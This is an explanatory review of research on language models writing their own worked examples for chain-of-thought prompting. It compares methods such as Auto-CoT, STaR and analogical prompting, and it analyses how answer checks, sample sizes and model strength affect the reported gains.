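# Self-generated reasoning demonstrations in weaker and stronger language models, and whether prompting gains transfer between models

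## Background: worked examples in prompts and who writes them

A self-generated demonstration is a worked example that a language model writes and then uses to answer a question. A language model is a program that continues a text, and the text a user supplies is the prompt. A few solved examples at the top of a prompt often raise the share of questions a model answers correctly. People first wrote these examples by hand. Since 2022, researchers have also had models write them, which saves labour and allows each question to have its own examples. It is less clear whether weaker models gain as much from this as stronger ones, and whether a gain measured on one model carries over to others. In this literature, a weaker model is one that scores lower on the tests in question, usually because it is smaller or older.

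### What the prompts look like

Suppose a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 of them for lunch and then buys 6 more. It now has 9. The simplest prompt for this problem adds an instruction and no examples:

> A cafeteria has 23 apples. It uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now? Let's think step by step.

A prompt with a hand-written demonstration puts a solved problem first:

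> Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans with 3 balls in each. How many balls does he have now? *Two cans of 3 balls make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11.* The answer is 11.
>
> A cafeteria has 23 apples. It uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now?

To get a self-generated demonstration, the user supplies the cafeteria problem and asks the model to make up and solve a similar one. The model might write:

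> A bakery has 31 loaves. It sells 25 and bakes 8 more. How many loaves does it have now? *After the sales it has 31 − 25 = 6 loaves, and 6 + 8 = 14.* The answer is 14.

It then solves the cafeteria problem with the bakery example in view.

Each demonstration has a question, a rationale and an answer. The rationale, in italics above, is the written reasoning between the question and the answer. In a hand-written demonstration, a person wrote the rationale, and every question in a test usually gets the same set of demonstrations. In a self-generated demonstration, the model that will use the rationale also writes it. The question may come from the model or from an existing collection.

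Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a model to write out its reasoning before its answer. Few-shot prompts do this with demonstrations, and zero-shot prompts do it with only an instruction. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the few-shot form in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote eight demonstrations by hand and tried them on several families of models. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, the largest version of Google's PaLM model scored 18% when the demonstrations gave only answers and 57% when they also included reasoning. Later that year, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) introduced the zero-shot form in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on the same test from 10.4% to 40.7%.

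According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explicit instructions to reason later replaced worked examples of this kind. Many current systems are reasoning models, which don't need the instruction because their developers trained them to reason at length before answering.

### The tests

Six tests recur in this research. Two of them supply most of the older numbers.

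- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Researchers normally report accuracy on its 1,319 test questions.
- MATH has 12,500 competition problems in seven subjects, among them algebra, geometry and probability, at five levels of difficulty.
- MedQA collects questions in the style of medical licensing examinations. Its United States portion has 1,273 test questions with four options each.
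- BIG-Bench Hard is a selection of 23 varied tasks, such as sorting words and working out dates, on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong secondary-school students. It has 15 problems, each with a whole-number answer.
- GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them to be hard to answer even with a web search.

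GSM8K is now much less useful for distinguishing between good models. *From Observation to Intervention* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 87% with hand-written demonstrations and about 92% with its own, which leaves a stronger model almost no room to show a gain.

### Three routes to a self-generated demonstration

The oldest method takes existing questions and has the model write only the rationales. In *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) grouped a test's questions by similarity, took a representative from each group, and used the model's "step by step" solutions as demonstrations. This did not require knowing the right answers, so the demonstrations could contain mistakes. One question asked how long a chef who must cook 9 potatoes and has already cooked 7 will take to cook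 the rest, at 3 minutes each. The correct answer is 6 minutes, but the model counted the potatoes already cooked and answered 21. When given demonstrations with this and similar mistakes, the model made the same error on a new potato question.

If the answers are known, a researcher can catch many such errors with an answer check, which keeps a generated rationale only if its final answer is correct. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, did this in Medprompt, a prompting recipe for medical questions. GPT-4 wrote a rationale and an answer for each training question, and the researchers discarded every question it got wrong. The check misses bad reasoning that leads to a correct answer. It also discards more rationales from weaker models, and on tasks where a model is weak. Ye and colleagues found that 86% of the candidates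 from Llama 3 8B passed the check on mathematics and 63% on logical tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the better model on most of these tests, the figures were 93% and 71%. The remaining questions will tend to be the easier ones, since the model could already solve them.

A model can also write the questions itself. Li, Wang and Li (2023) tested this in *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, using two calls, each consisting of one prompt and the model's response. In the first call, the model sees the test question and writes several similar questions with rationales and answers, so each test question gets its own set of demonstrations. In the second, the model receives these as ordinary demonstrations, followed by the test question.

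In the remaining approach, the model writes the examples and then answers the test question in the same output. The best-known version is analogical prompting, from *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

| Route | What the model writes | Are known correct answers needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing questions | Rationales and answers, usually in advance | Only for an answer check |
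| Separate call | Questions, rationales and answers | No |
| Same pass | Questions, rationales and answers, then the solution | No |

The two routes with invented questions have no answer key to check the model's answers against, so any mistakes it makes stay in the prompt.

It may also matter whether the model writes its examples in the same pass as its answer or in a separate call. Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Example, but the Process*, compared the two on five models and found the single pass better every time. On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 49.9% with no examples, 50.5% with examples from a separate call and 54.6% in a single pass. To test whether the single pass had just produced better examples, the researchers copied those examples into a fresh prompt, and accuracy was 52.2%. They concluded that most of the benefit comes from the act of writing the examples.

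That conclusion needs qualifying because the main experiments forbade written reasoning, both in the examples and in the final answer. This is why GPT-4o's scores are so low. A model that isn't allowed to write out its reasoning has more to gain from any relevant text it produces first. When the researchers allowed reasoning on MATH, the single pass led in accuracy by 3.7 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and by only 0.4 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Yasunaga and colleagues had also tried generating the examples separately. They found the results comparable and kept the single pass because it was more convenient.

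### A gain over what?

The choice of comparison can change the size, or even the sign, of the gain a paper reports from self-generated demonstrations. The figures below, from Ye and colleagues, are accuracies for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K and on Date Understanding, a BIG-Bench Hard task.

| Prompt | GSM8K | Date Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no demonstrations | 7.0% | 42.0% |
| Instruction to reason, no demonstrations | 72.0% | 70.8% |
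| Hand-written demonstrations | 79.0% | 73.2% |
| Self-generated demonstrations, with answer check | 81.9% | 53.6% |

On GSM8K, the self-generated demonstrations raise the score by 75, 10 or 3 points, depending on the baseline. On Date Understanding, they raise it by 12 points compared with direct answers but lower it by 17 compared with a bare instruction to reason. The drop is partly because the model wrote its demonstrations for a reading test that deals heavily with historical events, while Date Understanding requires explicit calculation with dates.

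The term "no examples" is ambiguous. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, Li and colleagues report 31.4% under plain zero-shot prompting, while Yasunaga and colleagues report 75.0%. When both teams add an instruction to reason, the scores are close, at 73.4% and 75.8%. Most likely, one team's plain prompt led the model to give only an answer, while the other's let it show its working, which chat models tend to do unasked. A large gain over a plain zero-shot score may therefore have little to do with the examples. Similarly, in earlier work, Kojima and colleagues measured 48.7% for text-davinci-002 with eight hand-written demonstrations, 38 points above the plain prompt, but the one-sentence instruction alone had raised the score by 30 points.

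Fixed hand-written demonstrations make a stricter baseline. But when a model writes new examples for each question, they differ from the hand-written ones both in who wrote them and in how well they fit the question. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored 33.5% on MATH with its own demonstrations and 31.2% with hand-written ones, and they attributed the gain to the better fit. Demonstrations described as "hand-written" also vary in origin. Wei and colleagues composed their own eight examples, whereas Yasunaga and colleagues took five from the GSM8K training data.

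Retrieved demonstrations help separate the effect of who wrote the examples from the effect of how well they fit the question. A search procedure picks examples for each test question from a pool of solved problems, usually by how similar the questions are. If the pool has human-written rationales, the examples fit the question but are still written by people. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy with such examples was slightly higher than with a fixed set on GSM8K (48.0% against 46.9%) and clearly higher on AQuA, a test of algebra word problems (39.7% against 35.8%).

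Retrieved examples are not always the stronger baseline, however. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested much longer prompts, with up to 128 demonstrations, and averaged the results over five models. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, the most similar examples did worse than the least similar ones. Their explanation is that two problems can look alike and still need different methods. A self-generation method that outperforms retrieved examples on such a task may have outperformed a poor selection of examples.

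### Writing an example and using one

Self-generation requires two abilities. The model has to write a good demonstration, which means finding a relevant question of suitable difficulty and solving it correctly. It also has to follow the reasoning in a demonstration and apply the method to a different problem. If a weak model gains nothing from its own examples, a single accuracy figure does not show whether the examples are bad or the model is unable to learn from good ones.

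The second possibility does occur. Wei and colleagues gave all their models the same sound, hand-written demonstrations, and only models with roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or more benefited. Smaller models imitated the form but produced reasoning the researchers called "fluent but illogical", and they often scored lower than with no rationales. That threshold has since fallen a long way. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, scored 7 points higher on GSM8K with hand-written demonstrations than with only an instruction to reason.

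Chung and colleagues found that models often did better with rationales they had written themselves than with those of a stronger model, even though the stronger model makes fewer mistakes. They suggest that a model can follow its own style of reasoning more easily. Self-written rationales also had an advantage over those supplied with the dataset, but it shrank as models became more capable, which fits the idea that stronger models can learn from a wider range of examples.

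An experimenter has to vary the writer and the reader independently to separate the ability to write demonstrations from the ability to use them. The target model reads the prompt and is scored on its answers. The source model is the one that wrote the demonstrations, or the one for which someone optimized the prompt. In self-generation, the same model is both source and target. Researchers can test writing ability by giving one target model demonstrations from several sources, and test the ability to use demonstrations by giving several target models the same set. Prompt transfer means running a prompt built for one model on another and measuring how much of the gain remains.

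## Why a weaker model writes worse demonstrations

In *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought*, Jin and Lu (2024) had a model write a set of demonstrations and then rewrite each one with the others in view, so that they settled into a common style. Averaged over ten tests, these demonstrations scored higher than hand-written ones with GPT-3.5 (82.0% against 80.9%) but lower with Mixtral-8x7B, a weaker model (74.0% against 74.8%). Jin and Lu suggested that this was because self-generated demonstrations, unlike hand-written ones, vary in quality with the model used.

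Mixtral's shortfall came entirely from one task, Coin Flip, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after some people have flipped it and others have not. On the other nine tests, its self-generated demonstrations averaged 74.0%, against 72.3% for the hand-written ones. The hand-written rationales for Coin Flip count the flips and check whether the total is even. The generated ones track the coin from person to person, which Mixtral does less reliably. A correct rationale can therefore still demonstrate a method that the model carries out poorly.

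More often, a weaker model's demonstrations are worse because it makes simple mistakes. When the correct answers are known, a typical pipeline for producing demonstrations has four steps, and the model's ability affects each one.

1. The model samples a rationale and an answer for each question in a collection. Sampling involves some randomness, so a second attempt can come out differently. A weaker model makes more mistakes here.
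2. A program applies the answer check. Some faulty rationales end in the right answer anyway, and a weaker model has more of them to let through.
3. The program stores the survivors in a pool. A question that the model never gets right adds nothing, so a weaker model's pool has fewer hard questions.
4. A selection rule takes a few demonstrations from the pool for the prompt. If the model's mistakes are concentrated in one type of question, the rule may pick several bad demonstrations at once.

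### What the answer check lets through

A rationale is sound if its reasoning is correct. Suppose that 90% of a stronger model's rationales are sound and 30% of a weaker model's are, and that every question has four options, so an unsound rationale still reaches the right answer a quarter of the time. Each model writes 1,000 rationales, and only those that reach the right answer are kept. The stronger model keeps all 900 sound rationales and 25 of the 100 unsound ones, so 97% of its 925 remaining rationales are sound. The weaker model keeps 300 sound rationales and 175 of the 700 unsound ones, so only 63% of its remaining 475 are sound.

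In general, let s be the share of rationales that are sound and g the probability that an unsound one reaches the right answer. Then:

> share kept = s + (1 − s)g
>
> sound share of those kept = s / (s + (1 − s)g)

The check multiplies the ratio of sound to unsound rationales by 1/g. With four options, the stronger model's ratio rises from 9:1 to 36:1 and the weaker model's from 3:7 to 12:7. More than a third of the weaker model's stored rationales are still unsound, because most of its rationales were unsound before the check.

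Checking the answer is much more effective at filtering out bad rationales when the answer could be almost any number, because a bad rationale seldom produces the correct one.

| Answer format | Assumed g | Sound after the check, if 90% were before | Sound after the check, if 30% were before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.5 | 95% | 46% |
| Four options | 0.25 | 97% | 63% |
| Open-ended number | 0.02 | over 99% | 96% |

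These numbers are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that every rationale is either sound or unsound, that a sound rationale always ends in the right answer, that unsound reasoning amounts to a blind guess, and that g is the same for both models and all questions.

The first assumption fails when the answer key contains mistakes, as Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues (2025) found in *Stands to Reason*. They tested whether five reasoning models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, could tell if an expression was meant idiomatically or literally, and read samples of the output from two datasets. Most of the smallest model's right answers were due to chance, as the yes-or-no row would suggest. But when the 14-billion-parameter model disagreed with the key, they sided with the model in 40% of the sampled cases on one dataset and 60% on the other, because the label was wrong or the example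 was ambiguous. They never sided with the smallest model in the sampled cases from either dataset. An answer check would therefore have discarded good rationales from the better model.

Unsound reasoning can also do much better than a blind guess. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model that works out 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and then states the product as 12. The product is 16, but the two mistakes cancel and the answer is correct. So g may be far from zero even on open-ended questions.

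### Measurements on real models

Advani examined solutions from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, science and general-knowledge questions. Three larger language models scored each step from 0 to 1, and a solution counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. Among solutions with correct answers, 50% of Mistral-7B's were flawed, compared with 55% of Llama 3 8B's and 69% of Qwen2.5-7B's.

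On GSM8K alone, the figure for Llama 3 8B was 59%. If the model answers about 80% of those questions correctly, which is roughly what Ye and colleagues measured, the formula above gives a g of about 0.7. With a value that high, many of the flaws must not have affected the answer. The scoring was also strict, since one wrong step in a four-step solution lowers the average to 0.75. The share of demonstrations that would mislead a reader is therefore probably well below 59%.

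Qwen2.5-7B had the highest rate of flaws even though it is a relatively strong model, perhaps because it writes longer solutions with more room for error. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions by hand and also found that, across model families, size is a poor guide to how often a model's reasoning is flawed. On AIME problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for mathematics had a lower rate of flawed reasoning behind correct answers than the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors. Difficulty had a clearer effect. A single 72-billion-parameter model had more flawed solutions among its correct answers as the problems got harder.

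*Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, which removes some of these differences because both models come from the same family. Solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning were 7% more common from the 9-billion-parameter model than from the 27-billion-parameter model on MATH, and 2% more common on GSM8K. The researchers read only 50 solutions per model, so these gaps reflect only a few solutions, but an automatic rating of 500 solutions showed similar trends.

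*ARBOR* (2026) compared three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, on the same questions. Most types of reasoning failure, such as settling on an answer too early, occurred about as often per 100 steps in the largest model as in the smallest. A smaller model may still make more errors per solution if it writes more steps. *Speculative Thinking* (2025) found that, in another model family, reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters wrote much longer answers than one with 32 billion, with a lot of redundant checking.

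Bad rationales are also hard to spot by eye. *From Small to Large* (2026) reproduces the responses of a smaller and a larger Qwen model to one medical question. The responses are equally fluent and confident and about the same length, but they differ on one anatomical fact that decides the answer. The answer check would catch this error, but a person skimming the pool for clumsy writing would miss it.

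### Why the surviving questions are easy

Suppose half the questions in a collection are easy and half are hard. A weaker model reasons soundly on 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and a stronger model on 95% and 70%. If unsound rationales never pass the check, hard questions make up 11% of the weaker model's pool and 42% of the stronger one's. If each question has four answer options, lucky guesses raise the share of hard questions in the weaker model's pool to 28%, but fewer than a third of those hard questions have a sound rationale. Either way, the weaker model's pool has few hard questions with sound rationales.

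These examples may not help much with hard test questions, because a two-step problem gives little idea of how to organize a seven-step one. *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data* (2023), which compared ways of choosing demonstrations, provides some indirect evidence for this. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, but choosing a typical question from each group of similar ones gave mostly problems with three or four. Those demonstrations generally did better than hand-written ones but trailed the paper's own selection method by 2.6%. The two selections differed in more than difficulty, so it is unclear how much of the gap the missing hard questions explain.

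### STaR and the minimum ability needed

The early training method STaR shows both the bias towards easy questions and a point below which self-generation fails altogether. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *STaR* (2022), using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The model saw a few worked examples and wrote a rationale for every question in a training set. The researchers kept the rationales that led to correct answers, trained the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. The steps before training are the same as those for making demonstrations.

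On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8%. On GSM8K, it rose only from 3.1% to 10.1%. By the end, GPT-J was still learning from only 25% of the GSM8K training questions, because it had no correct rationale for the rest. On addition, it generally did badly with numbers of a given length until it had mastered numbers one digit shorter.

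To cover more of the hard questions, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each question it had missed and asked it for a rationale leading to that answer. This raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA to 72.5%, but it raised the share of usable questions on GSM8K to only 30%.

Zelikman and colleagues reported that the older and smaller GPT-2 could not start improving by training on its own rationales, even on addition. They concluded that a model's initial accuracy must be above chance for the method to work. They also warned that the method accepts many poor rationales when questions have two possible answers.

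Checking answers doesn't fully screen out unsound rationales even when questions have five options. If an unsound rationale on CommonsenseQA reaches the right answer 20% of the time, GPT-J's initial accuracy of 36.6% implies that 57% of the rationales it kept were sound. But simple word associations can reach about 30% accuracy on this test without any reasoning. If unsound rationales succeed at that rate, the sound share falls to 26%, so the same initial accuracy is compatible with a mostly sound pool or a mostly unsound one.

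Prompting is less demanding than STaR because it needs perhaps eight good rationales rather than thousands. The minimum model size has also fallen. Llama 3 8B is only slightly larger than GPT-J, yet most of its mathematics rationales passed the answer check in Ye and colleagues' tests.

### Auto-CoT and the choice of questions

Without known answers, demonstrations can't be checked for correctness, so the selection rule has to keep out mistakes. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem with Auto-CoT, their grouping method described earlier. They first had text-davinci-002 solve all 600 problems in MultiArith, a test of multi-step arithmetic, with only an instruction to reason step by step. It got 128 (21.3%) wrong. When they sorted the problems into eight clusters by similarity, the error rate in the worst cluster was 52.3%.

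Choosing the most similar questions as demonstrations is risky when errors bunch together like this. A test question from the bad cluster gets several demonstrations with the same mistake, as with the potato problems described earlier. Zhang and colleagues retested the model on the 128 problems it had failed. It failed 46.9% of them again when the prompt contained its own solutions to similar questions, compared with 25.8% when the prompt contained its solutions to randomly chosen ones.

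Taking one question per cluster limits the damage a bad cluster can do. Auto-CoT also rejects questions longer than 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) and rationales with more than five steps, because long demonstrations are more often wrong. On GSM8K, these rules and a check that the answer appears in the rationale cut the average number of wrong demonstrations in a set of eight from 3 to 1.7. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, the average stayed at 2.3 out of six.

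The model can also get short problems wrong. In one GSM8K demonstration that survived filtering, a shop has 100 customers on the first day and 50 more than that on the second, and the total by the third day is 500. The model gave 500 as the number of customers on the third day, but the correct answer is 250. The length limits improve accuracy, but they also push the set further towards simple questions.

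A model that often fails without examples can still produce useful demonstrations. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, scored 31.8% on GSM8K with the step-by-step instruction, 59.4% with hand-written demonstrations, and 62.8% with Auto-CoT demonstrations. It was evidently much better at following examples than its score without them suggested, and the selection rules had removed some of the worst demonstrations.

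### What extra samples, votes and outside checks can replace

Retrying is the simplest remedy for low ability, but it usually adds hard questions to the pool with bad explanations. If one attempt passes the answer check with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose that on a hard four-option question only 5% of a model's rationales are sound, and the rest reach the right answer by chance a quarter of the time. Each attempt then has a 29% chance of passing, and ten attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one correct answer. But only 17% of the rationales that pass are sound.

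If the answer is an open-ended number and g is 0.02, at least one of ten attempts passes only about half the time, but 72% of the rationales that pass are sound. Retrying is therefore much safer on such questions, if errors rarely cancel out.

Zelikman and colleagues estimated that drawing ten samples takes about ten times as long as drawing one. They also found that sampling with more randomness to solve more problems led to worse models, since more bad reasoning was kept because it reached correct answers. Wang and colleagues likewise found that drawing more samples did not close the gap between the accuracy of final answers and that of full solutions.

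Small models need less computation per attempt, however, so a fair comparison can allow them more attempts. Bansal and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B three attempts for each attempt by Gemma 2 27B, so that both used about the same amount of computation. The smaller model solved 11% more of the MATH questions at least once, and models trained on its solutions did better. When both models had one attempt per question, training on the smaller model's solutions gave worse results. These were training experiments with many solutions per problem, so they don't show that the smaller model's rationales would also work better in a prompt.

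Voting can replace known answers as a way to select solutions. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu et al., 2022) sampled 32 solutions per question from the largest PaLM model and kept those that reached the most common answer. On GSM8K, answers that more samples agreed on were more likely to be correct. Training on the selected solutions raised the model's GSM8K score from 74.4% to 82.1%. The same method, with 40 samples per question, raised the much weaker UL2's score from 6.4% to 7.9%.

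A majority vote picks the most common answer, so a model that is right 40% of the time can still produce the right result if its wrong answers are scattered. But if half of its attempts share the same misreading, the vote picks the wrong answer, and more samples only make that more certain. The bad cluster in MultiArith suggests that shared misreadings are common. Zelikman and colleagues got significantly worse results in STaR when they replaced known answers with majority votes.

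Voting among several sampled answers to each test question can also make up for poor demonstrations. Huang and colleagues had PaLM write its own demonstrations using a step-by-step instruction, a method that was only 43% accurate, and did not check them. With a vote among 40 answers per test question, these demonstrations gave 74.2% on GSM8K, almost the same as the 74.4% from hand-written ones. Voting with only the step-by-step instruction gave 70.1%. The researchers credited the variety of the generated demonstrations, because they used 80 examples spread over 20 prompts, compared with eight written by people. The method required 40 answers for every test question, and PaLM was among the strongest models of its time.

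A different model can also check the solutions. When Bansal and colleagues did not screen against the known answers, more than 65% of the Gemma solutions on MATH were wrong. Screening by Google's stronger Gemini models reduced this to about 25%. The judge then supplies the ability the small model lacks, but the user has to pay for a second model. Asking a small model to check itself is cheaper but unreliable. In Advani's tests, prompts to critique or verify the reasoning made it worse in 78% of conditions. Even GPT-4o, a stronger judge, was poor at detecting faulty steps behind correct answers, Wang and colleagues found.

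How much work these remedies add depends on how often the demonstrations have to be made. A fixed set needs the extra work only once. Jin and Lu calculated that four rounds of rewriting added 5.8% to the number of model calls needed for the GSM8K test. A method that generates new examples for every test question needs the extra samples or the outside judge each time.

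## One self-generation method tried on weaker and stronger models

In analogical prompting, a model writes its own examples just before solving a problem. Nothing checks the answers in those examples, so a weak model should benefit less than a strong one. Yasunaga and colleagues tried the method on four OpenAI models of increasing strength and concluded that it suits stronger models. But their weakest models solved so few problems that almost no prompt could make a difference, and the strongest models in the same paper gained little.

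### The prompt

In the prompt, the problem is followed by instructions to recall several relevant problems, different from each other and from the original, and explain how to solve each one. The model must then copy out the original problem and solve it in the same output.

In one case, the problem was to find the probability that both pilots in an airline crew of six get fish when three steak meals and three fish meals are handed out at random. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles without putting them back, and solved each by multiplying the probabilities of successive draws. It then solved the pilot problem the same way: 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

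Small changes to the prompt affect accuracy. Some models write nearly the same problem several times unless the prompt asks for distinct ones. Without that request, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 75.9% on GSM8K and from 37.3% to 35.2% on MATH. With one self-generated example instead of five, it scored 76.1% on GSM8K, slightly less than the 76.7% it scored with five fixed examples.

### Results on four OpenAI models

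The main evidence about model strength comes from GSM8K. The fixed and retrieved examples both came from its training data.

| Prompt | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to reason, no examples | 2% | 6% | 22% | 50% |
| Five fixed examples | 2% | 10% | 43% | 54% |
| Five retrieved examples | 3% | 11% | 47% | 57% |
| Self-generated examples | 2% | 9% | 48% | 61% |

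Yasunaga and colleagues concluded that the two weaker models do better with examples from the training data, while the two stronger ones do better with their own. They suggested that stronger models write more relevant and useful examples.

Chance could account for the gaps in the weaker models. If two prompts have true accuracies p and q on a test of n questions, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is roughly:

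> √( p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n )

The table below assumes the usual 1,319 test questions, so one percentage point is about 13 questions. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Self-generated minus fixed | Standard error | Self-generated minus retrieved | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.6 |
| text-davinci-001 | −1 | 1.1 | −2 | 1.2 |
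| text-davinci-002 | +5 | 1.9 | +1 | 1.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | +7 | 1.9 | +4 | 1.9 |

The formula treats the two scores as independent, but both prompts were tested on the same questions, so the true errors are probably somewhat smaller. However, rounding the published scores to whole points adds uncertainty. The advantage over fixed examples in the two stronger models is probably real, while the disadvantage in the two weaker models may be due to chance.

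The weak models also had trouble using good examples. Correct, relevant examples from the training data raised text-curie-001 only from 2% to 3%. Its failure with self-generated examples therefore doesn't show whether those examples were bad.

The four models also differ in more than size. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 only on sample responses, and also used reinforcement learning from human feedback for text-davinci-003, which uses people's judgements of a model's output. Better training in following instructions might help a model write examples in the requested form even if it got no better at mathematics.

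Yasunaga and colleagues also gave the text-davinci models a demonstration of how to generate examples, which they did not give to GPT-3.5-turbo or Google's PaLM 2. The 7-point gain for text-davinci-003 therefore includes any benefit from that demonstration.

The pattern changes when the baseline is the instruction to reason. Self-generated examples then add 0, 3, 26 and 11 points, with the largest gain on text-davinci-002. An unusually low baseline may explain part of that gain, since the model scored 22% here but 40.7% when Kojima and colleagues tested it with a similar instruction.

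### Smaller gains in stronger models

GPT-3.5-turbo and PaLM 2 were already much better than text-davinci-003 at GSM8K, and they gained less from writing their own examples.

| Model and test | Fixed examples | Self-generated examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, GSM8K | 54.0% | 61.0% | 7.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, GSM8K | 76.7% | 77.8% | 1.1 |
| PaLM 2, GSM8K | 80.7% | 81.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MATH | 34.9% | 37.3% | 2.4 |
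| PaLM 2, MATH | 34.3% | 34.8% | 0.5 |

Self-generated examples eliminated 15% of text-davinci-003's errors on GSM8K but only about 5% of the errors of the two stronger models, so having fewer errors to correct doesn't fully explain the stronger models' smaller gains. The extra demonstration given to text-davinci-003 may account for some of the difference.

The 1-point gains could also be due to chance. In a similar comparison by Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5 answered about 22% of GSM8K questions correctly with only one of the two types of example. That gives a standard error of √(0.22/1319), or about 1.3 points, for the difference in accuracy.

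GPT-3.5-turbo gained more on some other tasks than on GSM8K. Compared with three hand-written examples, its self-generated examples raised accuracy by 6.8 points on sorting words, 6.0 on questions about coloured objects and 5.2 on a logical deduction task, but lowered it by 0.4 on a task about the timing of events. A small gain on GSM8K therefore does not mean that a model is too strong to benefit from generating its own examples.

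The only results for GPT-4 are on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. For these, Yasunaga and colleagues also had the model write a short tutorial on the main concepts before its examples. Without the tutorial, models tended to choose problems that resembled the original only on the surface.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5, one attempt | GPT-4, one attempt | GPT-3.5, best of ten | GPT-4, best of ten |
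|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fixed examples | 11% | 17% | 27% | 31% |
| Self-generated examples | 13% | 17% | 25% | 32% |
| Self-generated tutorial and examples | 15% | 19% | 29% | 37% |

With one attempt per problem, the full method raises GPT-3.5's score by 4 points and GPT-4's by 2, so the weaker model seems to benefit more. If a problem counts as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, the gains are 2 and 6 points, and the stronger model gains more. The test had only 50 problems, and the scores are averages of two runs. A gain of 2 points is one extra problem per run, while the standard error of a 15% score on 50 problems is about 5 points, so these results can't show which model benefits more.

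### Good examples behind wrong answers

Yasunaga and colleagues read the examples behind 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, drawn equally from GSM8K and MATH.

| Generated examples | Problem solved | Problem not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 6 | 10 |
| Relevant, with incorrect solutions | 9 | 12 |
| Relevant and correct | 35 | 28 |

Good examples were somewhat more common when the model solved the problem, but more than half of the failures, 28 in all, also came after good examples. In 12 of these, the model could not apply the example's method to the new problem, often because the new problem was harder. In eight, it followed an example too closely. The other eight involved calculation errors and other mistakes. Better examples might have prevented some of the failures, but the model also had trouble using good ones.

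Li and colleagues found a much stronger link on GSM8K. All five generated examples were correct in 13 of 20 cases where the final answer was right, but in only 2 of 20 where it was wrong. This does not show that the bad examples caused the wrong answers, because in their method the model writes problems similar to the test question, and a model that cannot solve the question will often fail on the variants too.

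### Writing the examples in a separate call

Li and colleagues tested their two-call method, self-contemplation prompting (SEC), on Llama 2 34B (an open model from Meta), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table averages their results on GSM8K, MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and C-Eval (a similar test in Chinese). It leaves out a science test for which GPT-4 wrote the rationales in the fixed examples.

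| Model | Gain over fixed examples | Gain over an instruction to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 34B | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0.3 | 5.6 |

All three models gained a similar amount over the instruction and very little over fixed examples. GPT-3.5 gained the most in the first column, but its lead comes from differences of a point or two on individual tests. In these results, a weaker model benefits about as much as a stronger one.

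Li and colleagues compared SEC with fixed examples on GSM8K, using text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo, and found that SEC did worse on the two older, weaker models. These models often wrote only one usable example or departed from the required format after the first, so the researchers used one example for each of them and five for GPT-3.5-turbo. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of model strength with that of the number of examples.

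With text-davinci-002, the weakest of the three, SEC did worse than fixed examples, while analogical prompting had beaten them by 5 points. Yasunaga and colleagues had shown the model how to write examples, which may explain some of the difference. A model can fail at self-generation because it doesn't follow the format, even if it could solve suitable examples.

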